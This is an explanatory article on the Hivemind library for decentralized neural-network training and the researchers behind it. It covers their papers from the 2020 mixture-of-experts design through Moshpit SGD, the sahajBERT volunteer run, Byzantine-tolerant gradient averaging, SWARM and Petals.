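# The researchers who built Hivemind: their roles, papers and later work

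## From a two-author paper to a software project, 2020

Hivemind is an open-source library for training neural networks on many computers connected over the ordinary internet. It works with PyTorch, a widely used Python framework for building them. A team called Learning@home publishes Hivemind and says in the README that it is meant for training one large model on hundreds of machines belonging to different universities, companies and volunteers.

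The library grew out of a 2020 paper by Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev. Ryabinin was then at Yandex, the Russian technology company, and at HSE University in Moscow. The paper lists Gusev as independent. Ryabinin had earlier interned in machine learning at Yandex Translate and at Replika, which makes a companion chatbot. He later earned a doctorate at HSE on decentralized deep learning.

In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) began by estimating that the cluster behind GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, cost more than $250 million, far more than most researchers could afford. The same sum would buy 100,000 desktop PCs at $2,500 each, with far more combined computing power. Desktops at that price typically had gaming graphics cards 50 to 80 percent as fast at deep learning as Nvidia's V100 data-center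 chip. Ryabinin and Gusev roughly estimated that 10,000 such PCs would have 8 to 15 times the throughput of a server pod with 512 V100s.

Borrowing PCs was an old idea. In volunteer computing, many independent people lend their machines to one large computation. Folding@home, a well-known example, simulates how proteins move. Its work splits into pieces that a PC can finish alone, but training a neural network is harder to split. A network learns from batches of examples. A forward pass turns a batch into predictions, and a backward pass computes the gradients, which show which way to adjust each of the model's numbers to reduce the error. All the numbers then shift slightly in those directions before the next batch begins.

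Engineers commonly spread this work over several machines with data-parallel training. Each participating computer, or peer, holds the whole model, processes its own part of the batch and shares its gradients. Peers usually share them through All-Reduce, a family of protocols for jointly computing an average. In a common version, each peer collects a different slice of the gradients from all the others, averages it and sends the result back, so no central server has to receive everything. But the model must fit on each machine, and one slow or disconnected peer can delay the average for all.

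Model-parallel training gets around the memory limit by dividing the model's layers among several peers and passing each batch from one to the next. This works poorly over home connections because every hop adds a network delay, and the chain breaks if one PC drops out.

### The Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts

Ryabinin and Gusev designed a layer, the Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts (DMoE), that keeps working when it loses some of its parts. A mixture-of-experts layer is made of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating function picks a few of them to process each input. In a DMoE, the experts sit on different volunteers' machines. Ryabinin and Gusev wanted room for up to millions of experts, too many for a gating function to score one by one. They also couldn't trust any single machine to keep the list of experts, because machines join and leave all the time.

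They dealt with the scoring by placing the experts on a grid with *d* dimensions and *M* positions along each. An expert's address is a set of coordinates, (u₀, u₁, …), one for each dimension. The gating function has one small linear layer per dimension, and for an input *x* each of these layers produces *M* numbers. An expert's score is the sum of the numbers at its coordinates:

g(x, f) = g₀(x)[u₀] + g₁(x)[u₁] + …

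With 4,096 experts on a 64 by 64 grid, an ordinary gating function would compute 4,096 scores for every input. Here one layer scores the 64 rows and another scores the 64 columns, which makes 128 scores. An expert's score is the sum of its row and column scores, so if row 5 gets 1.2 and column 40 gets 0.7, the expert at (5, 40) gets 1.9. The drawback is that all the experts in a row share that row's part of the score, so the gating function cannot score each of them independently. Some places on the grid are left empty so that new volunteers can add experts midway through training.

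To find the chosen experts, peers use a distributed hash table (DHT), a key-value store spread over many peers with no central server. Each peer has a number, a hash function turns each key into a number, and the peers whose numbers are closest to the key's hold the entry. A peer looking for an entry contacts the closest peers it has on record, gets the addresses of closer ones, and repeats. In Kademlia, the DHT design that Ryabinin and Gusev adopted, the number of requests grows only logarithmically with the number of peers. BitTorrent file sharing uses the same type of protocol, as the developers noted on the early Hivemind home page.

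Each machine regularly announces its experts in the DHT, with its address and the time, so that peers can ignore outdated entries. The DHT also lists the columns with live experts in each row of the grid. If each input goes to four experts on the 64 by 64 grid, the peer keeps the four rows with the highest scores, looks up which columns in those rows have experts, adds the column scores to the row scores and chooses the four experts with the highest totals.

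The peer then sends the input to those four experts and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Each expert's weight is exp(g(x, f)) divided by the sum of that quantity over the chosen experts, so the weights add up to 1. If a machine has crashed or takes too long, the peer leaves out that machine's expert and rescales the remaining weights. For example, if the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third expert is lost, the other weights become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Because experts are left out this way throughout training, Ryabinin and Gusev expected them to develop overlapping specialties, which would make the model less dependent on any one machine.

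Learning@home was at first their name for the whole scheme built around this layer. Each volunteer's computer runs one process that forms batches and sends them through the model, another that computes and updates the experts on the graphics card, and a DHT node. The first process can have hundreds of batches under way at once. This hides the network delay but produces stale gradients, because other batches have already changed an expert by the time the gradient for one batch arrives. Storing the intermediate results of so many unfinished batches would also fill the card's memory. They therefore had each expert repeat its forward computation during the backward pass, which takes about a third more computation. Without that step, throughput on Transformer layers, the kind in modern language models, was about a ninth as high at a network delay of 100 milliseconds.

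### Experiments under simulated conditions

The design assumed that throughput would stay high despite slow connections and that a model would still learn from stale gradients. Ryabinin and Gusev tested these assumptions without volunteers. They simulated volunteer conditions by adding artificial delays and failures, and ran a further check on rented cloud machines.

To measure throughput, Ryabinin and Gusev built a model of 224 identical blocks, spread it over four GTX 1080 graphics cards and added a random delay after each block. Even with delays approaching 200 milliseconds, Learning@home kept nearly all its speed, while model-parallel training slowed down quickly. They also ran a test on three cloud machines with Tesla K80 cards, in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe, where the real delay averaged about 92 milliseconds. With simple feed-forward blocks,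 Learning@home processed 300.8 samples per second, roughly 40 times the 7.23 of model-parallel training. With Transformer blocks, the figures were 0.68 and 0.01. Ryabinin and Gusev noted that model-parallel training was not designed for slow links, which made it an easy baseline to beat.

They also timed the search for experts. Finding the best four took 317 milliseconds with 100 DHT nodes, 528 with 1,000 and 764 with 10,000, so the search took about 2.4 times as long in a network 100 times larger.

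To test whether stale gradients spoil learning, they used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits so easy for modern networks that any trouble should come from the delays. They compared a plain feed-forward network with three DMoE networks that did the same amount of computation per input, using four experts at a time. The smallest DMoE network had 64 experts and the largest had 4,096, with 1,024 in each of its four layers, according to the prototype's settings in Ecosyste.ms' *Learning@home*, an entry in an open index of software projects. In the harsher test, 64 workers each had an average delay of one second per batch. In the milder one, 16 workers each had an average delay of 0.1 seconds. In a further test, every expert failed to respond one time in ten. Longer delays hurt all the models, but they hurt the DMoE networks much less, and the largest DMoE network least.

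The last experiment trained Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The DMoE version had 256 experts in 16 layers and ran with 32 trainers, an average delay of one second and a 10 percent failure rate. Its settings included extra regularization (a guard against memorizing the training data) from code by Tim Dettmers, who later co-authored several of the team's papers. The pattern resembled the one on MNIST, except that the failures improved the result. Ryabinin and Gusev attributed this to an effect like dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from overfitting a small dataset.

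They wrote in their conclusion that Learning@home could scale to thousands of nodes. They had measured expert lookup at that scale, but none of the training runs they described used more than 64 trainers.

The reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, liked the idea better than the evidence. In the published reviews, one called the submission "light on empirical results" and asked why Learning@home beat the baseline even with no network delay. Another had expected tests at enormous scale after reading the introduction and was disappointed to find MNIST. Both raised their scores after the authors added experiments, the second because of the one with Transformer-XL. A third did not, arguing that it is hard to know how a peer-to-peer system will perform until someone deploys it. This reviewer wondered whether a demonstration and a deployment should have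 come before the paper, a fair objection that only working software could answer.

### From prototype to library

The software was under way long before the conference in December. Ryabinin's repository for the prototype dates from 10 February 2020, and Ecosyste.ms lists the Hivemind repository as created on 27 February. The *Learning@home* README on Ecosyste.ms describes the prototype as a testbed for reproducing the authors' experiments and directs anyone with practical plans to Hivemind.

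The differences they list matter when the computers involved belong to strangers. In the prototype, a peer needed the network address and port of the machine that held an expert. Hivemind made the connection through the DHT, so people could take part from behind a home router. Unlike the prototype, it also reported errors on a remote machine to the peer that had sent the request. The prototype used a standard version of Kademlia, which Hivemind modified to find live experts faster.

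On the home page for version 0.8, the Hivemind developers described the library as being in "the early alpha stage" and advised people with two or three servers of their own, or with a fast and reliable cluster, to use other tools. They presented the DMoE layer as the core of the library. Version 0.9.0 added decentralized parameter averaging, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of hivemind*. This let peers average their copies of a model without a central server, and was a step toward the team's 2021 papers on data-parallel training. Releases have continued, most recently with version 1.1.12 in January 2026, according to the *hivemind 1.1.12* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

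Ryabinin and Gusev wrote in the paper that the idea needed expertise in information security, distributed systems and crowdsourcing as well as deep learning, and that scientific collaboration was the best way to get it. They also warned that a single expert that returned invalid numbers, by accident or through malice, could corrupt the output of the whole network and spread the damage to other experts in the backward pass. Mixing several experts gave some protection, but the paper did not work out a full defense, and the team returned to the problem in 2021.

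Some people named on neither the paper nor the software citation also helped early on. In Hivemind's *Acknowledgements*, the developers thank Artem Babenko and Vladimir Aliev for discussions and for reviewing the paper, Dmitry Afanasiev for guidance on networking, and Jacob Steeves for discussions of peer-to-peer technology. They also credit students of the Yandex School of Data Analysis with helping to run the "first truly collaborative experiments".

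In an older README, the citation for Hivemind credits the "Learning@home team" collectively. That README also lists papers from 2022, so the collective credit lasted at least until then. The later citation, in the Ecosyste.ms record *hivemind*, names ten people: Max Ryabinin, Alexander Borzunov, Michael Diskin, Anton Gusev, Denis Mazur, Vsevolod Plokhotnyuk, Alexey Bukhtiyarov, Pavel Samygin, Anton Sinitsin and Artem Chumachenko. It is dated April 2020, but this is the date of the software and doesn't show that all ten were working on it by then.

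Commits, the individual changes saved to the code, give a different picture of who did the programming. Ecosyste.ms counted 584 over the project's history, of which 315 came from an account under a pseudonym. Ryabinin made 88 and Borzunov 81. Next among those listed under their full names are Diskin with 17, Gusev with 13, Mazur with 12 and Bukhtiyarov with 7, while Samygin, Sinitsin and Chumachenko have 3 each. The index shows no commits under Plokhotnyuk's full name. These counts are crude because a commit may fix a typo or add a whole subsystem, and they leave out design work and experiments.

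Gusev made thirteen commits to Hivemind, about 2 percent of the total, but co-wrote with one other person the paper that the library started from. Gusev is not an author of any of the seven later papers in Hivemind's README.

Dettmers co-authored four of those seven papers but is not among the ten software authors. Eduard Gorbunov and Gennady Pekhimenko, who first appear with Ryabinin and Plokhotnyuk on a 2021 paper about averaging over unreliable machines, are not among the ten either.

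## Optimization theory, volunteers and security, 2021

Ryabinin wrote three more papers on decentralized training in 2021, each with a different group of co-authors. All three used data-parallel training instead of the 2020 idea of spreading experts across the network. They dealt with averaging gradients over the internet, which goes wrong when a machine drops out, connections differ in speed, or somebody sends bad gradients.

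### Averaging in small groups

*Moshpit SGD* (2021) addresses the problem of machines that drop out during training. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. The paper came out on 4 March 2021, according to the news list on Eduard Gorbunov's *About me* page, and NeurIPS accepted it that September. Ryabinin and Gorbunov contributed equally. Their co-authors were Vsevolod Plokhotnyuk of Yandex and Gennady Pekhimenko of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian center for AI research.

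Gorbunov was a doctoral student in optimization at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT). In a CV, Gorbunov also lists posts from that time at HSE and at a joint laboratory of MIPT and Yandex's research division. The doctoral thesis covered two ways to reduce network traffic in distributed training: compressing the gradients, and letting each machine take several steps alone before exchanging results with the others. Moshpit SGD uses the second, and much of the paper consists of proofs that the algorithm converges. The proofs were probably Gorbunov's main contribution, though the equal-contribution mark doesn't show how the two divided the work.

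Ordinary All-Reduce works only if every peer finishes. If each of 1,024 peers independently has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a round, all of them will finish in only about one round in 170, whereas all the members of a group of 32 will finish about 85 percent of the time. One existing remedy was gossip, in which each peer averages only with a few fixed neighbors. Gossip tolerates failures, but a change at one end of the network takes many rounds to reach the other.

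In Moshpit SGD, peers average in small groups that change every round. For example, nine peers that hold the values 1 to 9 could form a three-by-three grid, with 1, 2 and 3 in the top row. In the first round each row averages its values, so the peers in the top row all hold 2, those in the middle row 5 and those in the bottom row 8. In the second round each column averages its 2, 5 and 8, so all nine peers end up with 5, the correct average. If a peer fails, only its group loses a round.

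The peers form these groups without a coordinator. Each peer averages one numbered slice within its group, and that number becomes its group number for the next round, so two peers that have just worked together always go to different groups. Each peer posts its address in the DHT under its new group number and finds its next partners there. Larger networks need larger groups or more dimensions. In groups of 32, 1,024 peers reach the exact average in two rounds if they fill the grid and none fails.

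In practice, peers fail and grids have gaps. Ryabinin and colleagues proved that all the peers' values still converge to the overall average, as long as each peer has some chance of completing a round and their order is random. For a simpler version with randomly drawn groups, they showed that the expected squared error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Unlike with gossip, the speed doesn't depend on the network's layout. They also showed that training with this imperfect average can take about as many steps as training with an exact one. That result assumes that all peers minimize the same function and that departing peers don't shift the average much.

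They then trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on 81 graphics cards of three different types in two data centers and an office, with artificial network delays. Moshpit SGD reached 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 1.3 times as fast as the best gossip-based method they tried. On 16 identical servers, it was only slightly faster.

In a second test they trained ALBERT-large, a compact language model, on up to 66 preemptible graphics cards spread over three continents. Training ran 1.5 times as fast as on a single cloud server with eight V100s. Together the cards had almost three times the server's raw computing power, so training used them less efficiently, but they cost less per hour to rent.

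### Training a Bengali model with volunteers

The second paper, *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021), used the software with real volunteers. It presented a method called DeDLOC, and NeurIPS accepted this paper too. Michael Diskin (Yandex and HSE), Alexey Bukhtiyarov (Yandex and MIPT) and Ryabinin contributed equally. Pekhimenko was again a co-author, along with five people from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and develops widely used software for them.

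In DeDLOC, each peer works through examples at its own pace, and the peers keep a running total in the DHT. When the total reaches a target, such as 4,096 examples, they average their gradients and update the model once. A slow laptop contributes fewer examples to the batch. The updates are mathematically equivalent to those of ordinary large-batch training, however many people take part.

The harder problem was deciding which peers should compute gradients, which should average them and which should do both. DeDLOC chooses the arrangement that gives the most updates per second:

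updates per second = min( Σᵢ sᵢcᵢ / B , minᵢ Σⱼ gⱼᵢ / P )

The first term is the pace of computing. Peer *i* can process *sᵢ* examples per second, *cᵢ* is 1 if the peer computes gradients and 0 if it doesn't, and *B* is the target batch size. The second term is the pace of averaging. It depends on the peer that is slowest to get back all *P* averaged gradients, where *gⱼᵢ* is the speed at which peer *j* returns its share of them to peer *i*. Computing and averaging run at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the overall pace. The solution must also stay within each machine's upload and download limits.

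Suppose the group can compute a batch in 10 seconds but needs 15 to average the gradients. One machine has a fast connection and a weak graphics card. If it stops computing and only averages, a batch might take 11 seconds to compute and 12 to average, and the group speeds up. Each peer worked out this division of labor itself with identical settings, so all arrived at the same plan. The calculation took less than 50 milliseconds, and the peers repeated it about twice a minute as machines joined and left.

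When Diskin and colleagues combined 8 servers with 16 slower workstations, this method averaged gradients 1.9 times as fast as All-Reduce. It made no real difference when all the machines had equal connections. In another test, on 16 cloud machines, slow connections slowed ALBERT-large training by a factor of about 2.5. Assigning the work better raised the speed by about 47 percent, and adding four machines without graphics cards, which only averaged gradients, brought the gain to more than 60 percent.

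They also recruited 40 volunteers, 30 of them Bengali speakers, to train a language model for Bengali, which has more than 230 million native speakers but had few such models. The participants voted to name the model sahajBERT. It used the ALBERT-large design and was trained on Wikipedia and a larger collection of web text.

The volunteers contributed 91 devices during the run, though usually only 15 to 35 were active at once. Training took 8 days and was 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight V100s. Some of that speed came from 16 preemptible cloud GPUs that the organizers added, which must have been a sizeable part of the hardware. Ryabinin and Gusev had imagined a network of home PCs in 2020, but the launch message sent people to free cloud notebooks from Google Colab and Kaggle and promised an option for local machines later.

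The finished model, sahajBERT, performed about as well as XLM-R Large, which its developers had trained on 500 data-center GPUs. On recognizing names in text, sahajBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.45, compared with 96.48 for XLM-R. On sorting news articles by topic, its accuracy was 91.97 percent, compared with 90.05 percent for XLM-R. sahajBERT had 17 million parameters and XLM-R had 560 million, but XLM-R also covered 99 other languages. Later, 14 volunteers spent 22 days training a version of sahajBERT about four times as large, which beat XLM-R on both tasks.

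sahajBERT was still a small model that fitted on each volunteer's graphics card. Its design also reuses the same weights in many layers, which leaves fewer gradients to send. The run therefore showed that volunteers could train a useful model together over the internet, but it did not test the 2020 plan for models too large for any one machine.

### Who did what on DeDLOC

At the end of the paper, Diskin and colleagues set out what each of the 16 authors did. The table gives the main contributions, with affiliations as of 2021.

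| Author | Affiliation | Work on DeDLOC and sahajBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Max Ryabinin | Yandex, HSE | Designed and led the research, supervised development and reviewed the code |
| Michael Diskin | Yandex, HSE | Derived the optimization problem for assigning work, ran the ALBERT experiments and built the dashboards |
| Alexey Bukhtiyarov | Yandex, MIPT | Wrote the core procedure for decentralized training with large batches |
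| Alexander Borzunov | Yandex, HSE | Proposed and wrote the authentication protocol with Saulnier |
| Dmitry Popov | Yandex, HSE | Added support for peers that cannot accept incoming connections and for averaging-only peers |
| Denis Mazur | MIPT | Integrated the networking library libp2p with Kashirin and Kobelev |
| Maxim Kashirin | HSE | Worked on libp2p with Mazur and Kobelev |
| Ilia Kobelev | Yandex, MIPT | Worked on libp2p with Mazur and Kashirin |
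| Anton Sinitsin | Yandex, HSE | Ran the image-recognition experiments with Pyrkin |
| Dmitry Pyrkin | HSE | Ran the image-recognition experiments with Sinitsin |
| Lucile Saulnier | Hugging Face | Built the tokenizer, which splits Bengali text into units, and worked on authentication |
| Quentin Lhoest | Hugging Face | Designed and wrote the system that streams training data to peers |
| Albert Villanova del Moral | Hugging Face | Tested the finished model on language tasks |
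| Yacine Jernite | Hugging Face | Helped to find the volunteers and assessed the environmental impact |
| Thomas Wolf | Hugging Face | First proposed a training run with community participants |
| Gennady Pekhimenko | University of Toronto, Vector Institute | Supervised the systems design |

The idea of a public run thus came from Hugging Face. Jernite helped find Neuropark, the online community whose members trained sahajBERT, and Lhoest's streaming system let them start before downloading the whole dataset. During training, Diskin, Saulnier, Ryabinin and Borzunov monitored progress, answered questions and tracked down errors. Omar Sanseviero and Tanmoy Sarkar, both thanked in the acknowledgements, helped organize the event and kept participants up to date.

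Bukhtiyarov and Mazur each made few commits to Hivemind under their own names, but according to the statement, Bukhtiyarov wrote the procedure at the center of DeDLOC, and Mazur helped to bring in libp2p, which the team needed to connect computers behind home routers. Six of the ten people in Hivemind's later software citation co-wrote this paper: Ryabinin, Borzunov, Diskin, Mazur, Bukhtiyarov and Sinitsin. Plokhotnyuk, another of the ten, is thanked in the acknowledgements for helping to build the training infrastructure. Popov, Kashirin and Kobelev wrote parts of the system but are not in the software citation.

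Borzunov and Saulnier's protocol let only approved volunteers join. Each volunteer signed in with a Hugging Face account, and a server checked the username against a list and issued a temporary pass. Peers then signed their messages to one another and rejected any without a valid pass. An approved volunteer could still send wrong gradients, either on purpose or because of a faulty machine.

### Checking one another's gradients

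Borzunov worked on that problem next, this time as an equal contributor with Gorbunov, and with Diskin and Ryabinin as the other authors. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* first appeared on 21 June 2021, according to *About me*, about two weeks after Gorbunov began an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The published version is Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022). Borzunov, then at Yandex and HSE, later led the work on Petals, the team's system for running large language models.

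Researchers call a peer Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. One such peer can ruin an ordinary average by sending a huge number. Most earlier defenses relied on a trusted central server or multiplied the network traffic, so they did not suit training a large model on volunteers' machines. Gorbunov and colleagues wanted a Byzantine-tolerant version of All-Reduce that needed no trusted peer and added little traffic.

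Their protocol first limits the damage that a peer can do in one step. It replaces the plain average with CenteredClip, a method from earlier work by Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues, which finds the value *x* that satisfies

Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

Here *gᵢ* is what peer *i* sent, and *τ* limits how much any one peer can influence the result. If four peers send 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, the plain average is 251.5. With *τ* = 1, CenteredClip gives 2.5. The differences between the peers' values and 2.5, each limited to a size of 1, are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to zero. The peer that sent 1,000 has no more influence than the peer that sent 1.

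A patient attacker could still do harm by nudging the result a little at every step. To catch this, peers check one another's gradients at random:

1. A publicly known random seed determines which examples each peer must use, so any other peer can repeat the calculation.
2. Before averaging, every peer publishes hashes of its gradients. These are short fingerprints that commit it to the numbers it has computed.
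3. After the step, the peers jointly draw random numbers to choose a few validators and the peers they will check. Nobody can predict or influence the draw.
4. Each validator recomputes the other peer's gradients instead of its own next ones, and makes an accusation if they don't match.
5. All the peers then repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the accused peer if its gradients were wrong, and the accuser if they were right.

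A malicious validator may not report an accomplice, but an attacker that keeps cheating will eventually be checked by an honest one. The peers separately test whoever does the averaging. Each peer publishes one number computed from its clipped difference along a random direction, and these numbers add up to zero if the average is correct. The extra traffic from these checks grows with the square of the number of peers but not with the size of the model, so it is small when the model is large.

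These guarantees assume that fewer than half of the peers are malicious. Every peer must have access to all the training data so that it can repeat another's work, which rules out training on private records. Attackers may collude and know almost everything about the system, but they cannot forge the signatures that honest peers attach to their messages. The basic protocol starts with a fixed list of peers, because an attacker who could keep joining under new names might soon control a majority. Gorbunov and colleagues proposed a probation period for newcomers, in which a peer must compute many correct gradients before any of those gradients count. They described this addition as a heuristic.

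In the main experiment, 16 peers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Seven were malicious and behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked together at every step until the others banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues tried six types of attack. In one, the attackers sent the opposite of their true gradients, multiplied by 1,000. In a subtler one, they coordinated small errors that stayed within the normal variation among peers.

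With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except the subtle one. It recovered from all six when two validators were used, which took up an eighth of the computing power. The other defenses failed against most of the attacks, even though they had a trusted server. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6 percent compared with ordinary All-Reduce.

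In a test with ALBERT-large, again with seven malicious machines out of 16, training also recovered from the attacks. The researchers left out the two attacks that required the most coordination, because these were hard to run efficiently across real machines. The attackers in all these tests followed scripts that the researchers had chosen, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the defense. The proofs cover a wider range of behavior, but only under the stated assumptions.

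Gorbunov and colleagues concluded that open projects could use the algorithm to train securely without screening every participant, although more engineering was needed to make such projects practical. For the team's next public run, described in *Training Transformers Together* (2022), the organizers used DeDLOC's training method and again authenticated volunteers through Hugging Face.

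## Larger models and the move to inference, late 2021 to 2023

Tim Dettmers joined the team for that run, and *Training Transformers Together* was their first joint paper. Dettmers was then a doctoral student at the University of Washington working on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In 2015 Dettmers had published a way to compress gradients to 8 bits before sending them. The method suited volunteer computing, where graphics cards have little memory and connections are slow.

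Quantization is a kind of rounding. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the software scales a set of numbers by the largest and rounds each to the nearest available level. One huge number would spread the levels too far apart to represent the others accurately. Dettmers's later block-wise method divides the numbers into small blocks and scales each separately, so an outlier affects only its own block.

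### A public run with an image model

At NeurIPS 2021 the organizers demonstrated a training run in progress and invited viewers to join it. The model generated images from captions, like OpenAI's DALL-E. Borzunov, Ryabinin, Dettmers, Lhoest and Saulnier contributed equally, and the other authors were Diskin, Jernite and Wolf. All eight except Dettmers had worked on DeDLOC.

The model had 64 layers and about 1.1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeDLOC requires every peer to hold the whole model, so the organizers had to shrink it. They shared weights among many of the layers, which cut the number of parameters to store and average to about an eighth, or roughly 140 million, without changing the amount of computation. The training software also keeps running statistics on each parameter, which the organizers stored in 8 bits and moved from the graphics card to ordinary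 memory. Peers sent large arrays of gradients in 8 bits and small ones in 16.

The training data were the first 100 million captioned images in LAION-400M, a public collection too large for most volunteers to download. The organizers converted each image into a compact code beforehand and streamed the codes to peers during training, which reduced the amount of data sent by a factor of about 18.

The run lasted two and a half months and completed about 80 percent of its planned 31,250 steps. Besides the authors, 37 volunteers took part for at least ten minutes. The finished model drew realistic pictures for some captions, but for others it got the colors and textures right and the shapes wrong. These pictures were the best 4 of every 128, as selected by a second model. The organizers thought that their model was too small to memorize everything in such a varied collection, but a much larger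 one would not have fitted on each volunteer's card.

### Dividing a model among unreliable machines

*SWARM Parallelism* (2023) returned to the problem of models too large for one machine. Ryabinin and Dettmers contributed equally, and Diskin and Borzunov were the co-authors. They acknowledged that the 2020 mixture-of-experts design worked only with certain kinds of neural network and needed connections of at least 1 Gb/s. They wanted to train an ordinary Transformer by dividing its layers into consecutive stages on different machines. This kind of model-parallel training had performed badly over slow links in the 2020 experiments.

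Ryabinin and colleagues argued that it was worth trying again because larger layers need less communication relative to computation. In a simplified model, a stage multiplies an *n* by *n* matrix of data by an *n* by *n* matrix of weights and sends the result to the next stage. The multiplication takes about *n*³ operations, but the result contains only *n*² numbers. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the computation by eight but the traffic by only four. Suppose a stage computes for 1 second and takes 2 seconds to send its output. With matrices four times as wide, it would compute for 64 seconds and send for 32, so the network would no longer be the bottleneck. They called this the square-cube law, after a principle in physics.

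They checked it on V100 cards connected at 500 Mb/s. The cards were busy 18 percent of the time with layers the size of those in BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 82 percent of the time with layers the size of GPT-3's. A network delay of 100 milliseconds, about the delay between two continents, reduced these figures to 3 and 60 percent.

Even with large layers, one machine dropping out can break the chain, so in SWARM several peers serve each stage and hold identical weights. Each small batch takes its own route through the stages. The routing process tracks how long each peer has spent working and picks the one with the smallest total, so a peer that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If a peer doesn't respond, the batch goes to another peer in the same stage. Once a stage has accumulated enough gradients, its peers average them with All-Reduce and update their weights.

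A stage that loses many peers can still slow down the others. Suppose three stages have ten peers each and four peers leave the second stage, so requests pile up there. Every few minutes the peers compare the queues, and a peer from the least busy stage moves to the busiest, downloads that stage's current weights and starts work. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one peer.

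For the main experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues rented 400 preemptible T4s, which are low-power data-center cards, and trained a language model for about four weeks. The model had three stages of 16 layers, and the layers in each stage shared weights, so it had only 1.01 billion parameters but needed as much computation as a model with about 13 billion. Its error fell much as it did when 128 A100s, which are far faster, trained the model with a conventional data-parallel method. A model with 13 billion separate parameters would have been a harder test, because the peers would have had about 13 times as much to store and average.

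The abstract gives the network bandwidth as less than 200 Mb/s. In a separate load test, however, T4 machines in the middle stage used an average of 318 Mb/s for uploads and 398 Mb/s for downloads, and averaging and other tasks would add about 100 Mb/s. On a connection of less than 200 Mb/s, the cards would probably have spent part of their time waiting. With shared weights, the T4s in the load test reached 92 percent of the speed they would have had on a perfect network, compared with 46 percent with separate weights for each layer.

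To test the rebalancing, they simulated training using a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving during the main run. In the last hour, throughput was 89 percent of the best possible when peers checked the queues every five minutes, compared with 45 percent when peers never changed stages.

Ryabinin and colleagues compared SWARM with GPipe, a standard system for training in stages, and with offloading, which keeps the model in a computer's ordinary memory and copies layers to the graphics card as needed. With layers the size of GPT-3's and a delay of about 100 milliseconds, SWARM was the fastest, taking 187 minutes per batch, compared with 218 for GPipe and 273 for offloading. With layers a third as wide, offloading was the fastest, taking 34 minutes, compared with 48 for SWARM and 109 for GPipe.

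### BigScience and BLOOM

In 2021 and 2022 Ryabinin also chaired the engineering and scaling group of BigScience, an open research collaboration building a large multilingual language model. According to BigScience's *Engineering scaling* page, the group covered how to train on several hundred graphics cards and make the best use of the available computing budget. Members discussed these topics but did not automatically get access to the supercomputer.

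The result was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience trained it conventionally, on a central machine, the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. More than 1,200 people registered for the project. The paper *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists Ryabinin and Dettmers among the engineering contributors. Saulnier, Jernite, Wolf and Villanova del Moral, all from the sahajBERT run, are among the major contributors, as is Colin Raffel. Younes Belkada is listed under organization. Raffel and Belkada soon joined the Hivemind researchers on another project.

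Anyone could download BLOOM, but few could run it because its weights took up 352 GB at 16 bits per parameter, far more than any single graphics card could hold.

### Petals

*PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) described a way for people to run a large model together. The team had previously worked on training new models, but now turned to inference, which means using a finished model, and fine-tuning, which means adapting one to a particular task. Petals used Hivemind to connect the participants' machines.

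A language model produces text one token, or piece of a word, at a time. Each token passes through a series of Transformer blocks, of which BLOOM has 70. In Petals, volunteers' computers act as servers, and each holds several consecutive blocks. The user's computer, called the client, keeps only the parts that turn tokens into numbers and use the final numbers to choose the next token. The client finds a chain of servers that together hold all the blocks and sends the numbers through it once for each new token. For BLOOM, the client needed 12 GB of ordinary memory and no graphics card.

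Servers announce in the DHT which blocks they hold and how fast they are. A new server takes the consecutive blocks where the network is slowest. If servers leave, others can switch blocks to fill the gap, but only if the switch is expected to raise total throughput by at least 20 percent, because it interrupts users of the old blocks. In a simulation with 206 servers that joined and left in daily cycles, throughput usually stayed within 10 to 15 percent of the best possible. When servers chose their blocks at random, some blocks were usually missing and the model could not run.

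#### Recovering from a failed server

Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so servers store intermediate results for the text so far. These results are lost if a server disconnects, so the client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. For example, if the server with blocks 21 to 30 disconnects after 500 tokens, the client finds another server with those blocks and sends it the 500 saved inputs together. The new server recomputes the missing results, and the other servers keep theirs.

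Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, compared this method with two simpler ones on a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. They split the model across four graphics cards and made one transfer in a thousand fail. For a text of 1,024 tokens, Petals generated 7.76 tokens per second, compared with 0.48 for starting again after every failure and 0.89 for recomputing all the earlier tokens at each step. When nothing failed, ordinary generation reached 15.5 tokens per second and Petals reached 10.7. They attributed the difference to Petals' less mature code.

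#### What quantization added

With 8 GB of graphics memory per server, BLOOM's 352 GB would need a chain of 44 servers. Storing the weights in 8 bits cuts the chain to 22, which halves the number of network hops and makes a failure less likely. Petals used a method that Dettmers and Belkada had published with two other researchers earlier in 2022. The method keeps the outliers, about 0.1 percent of the values, in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8.

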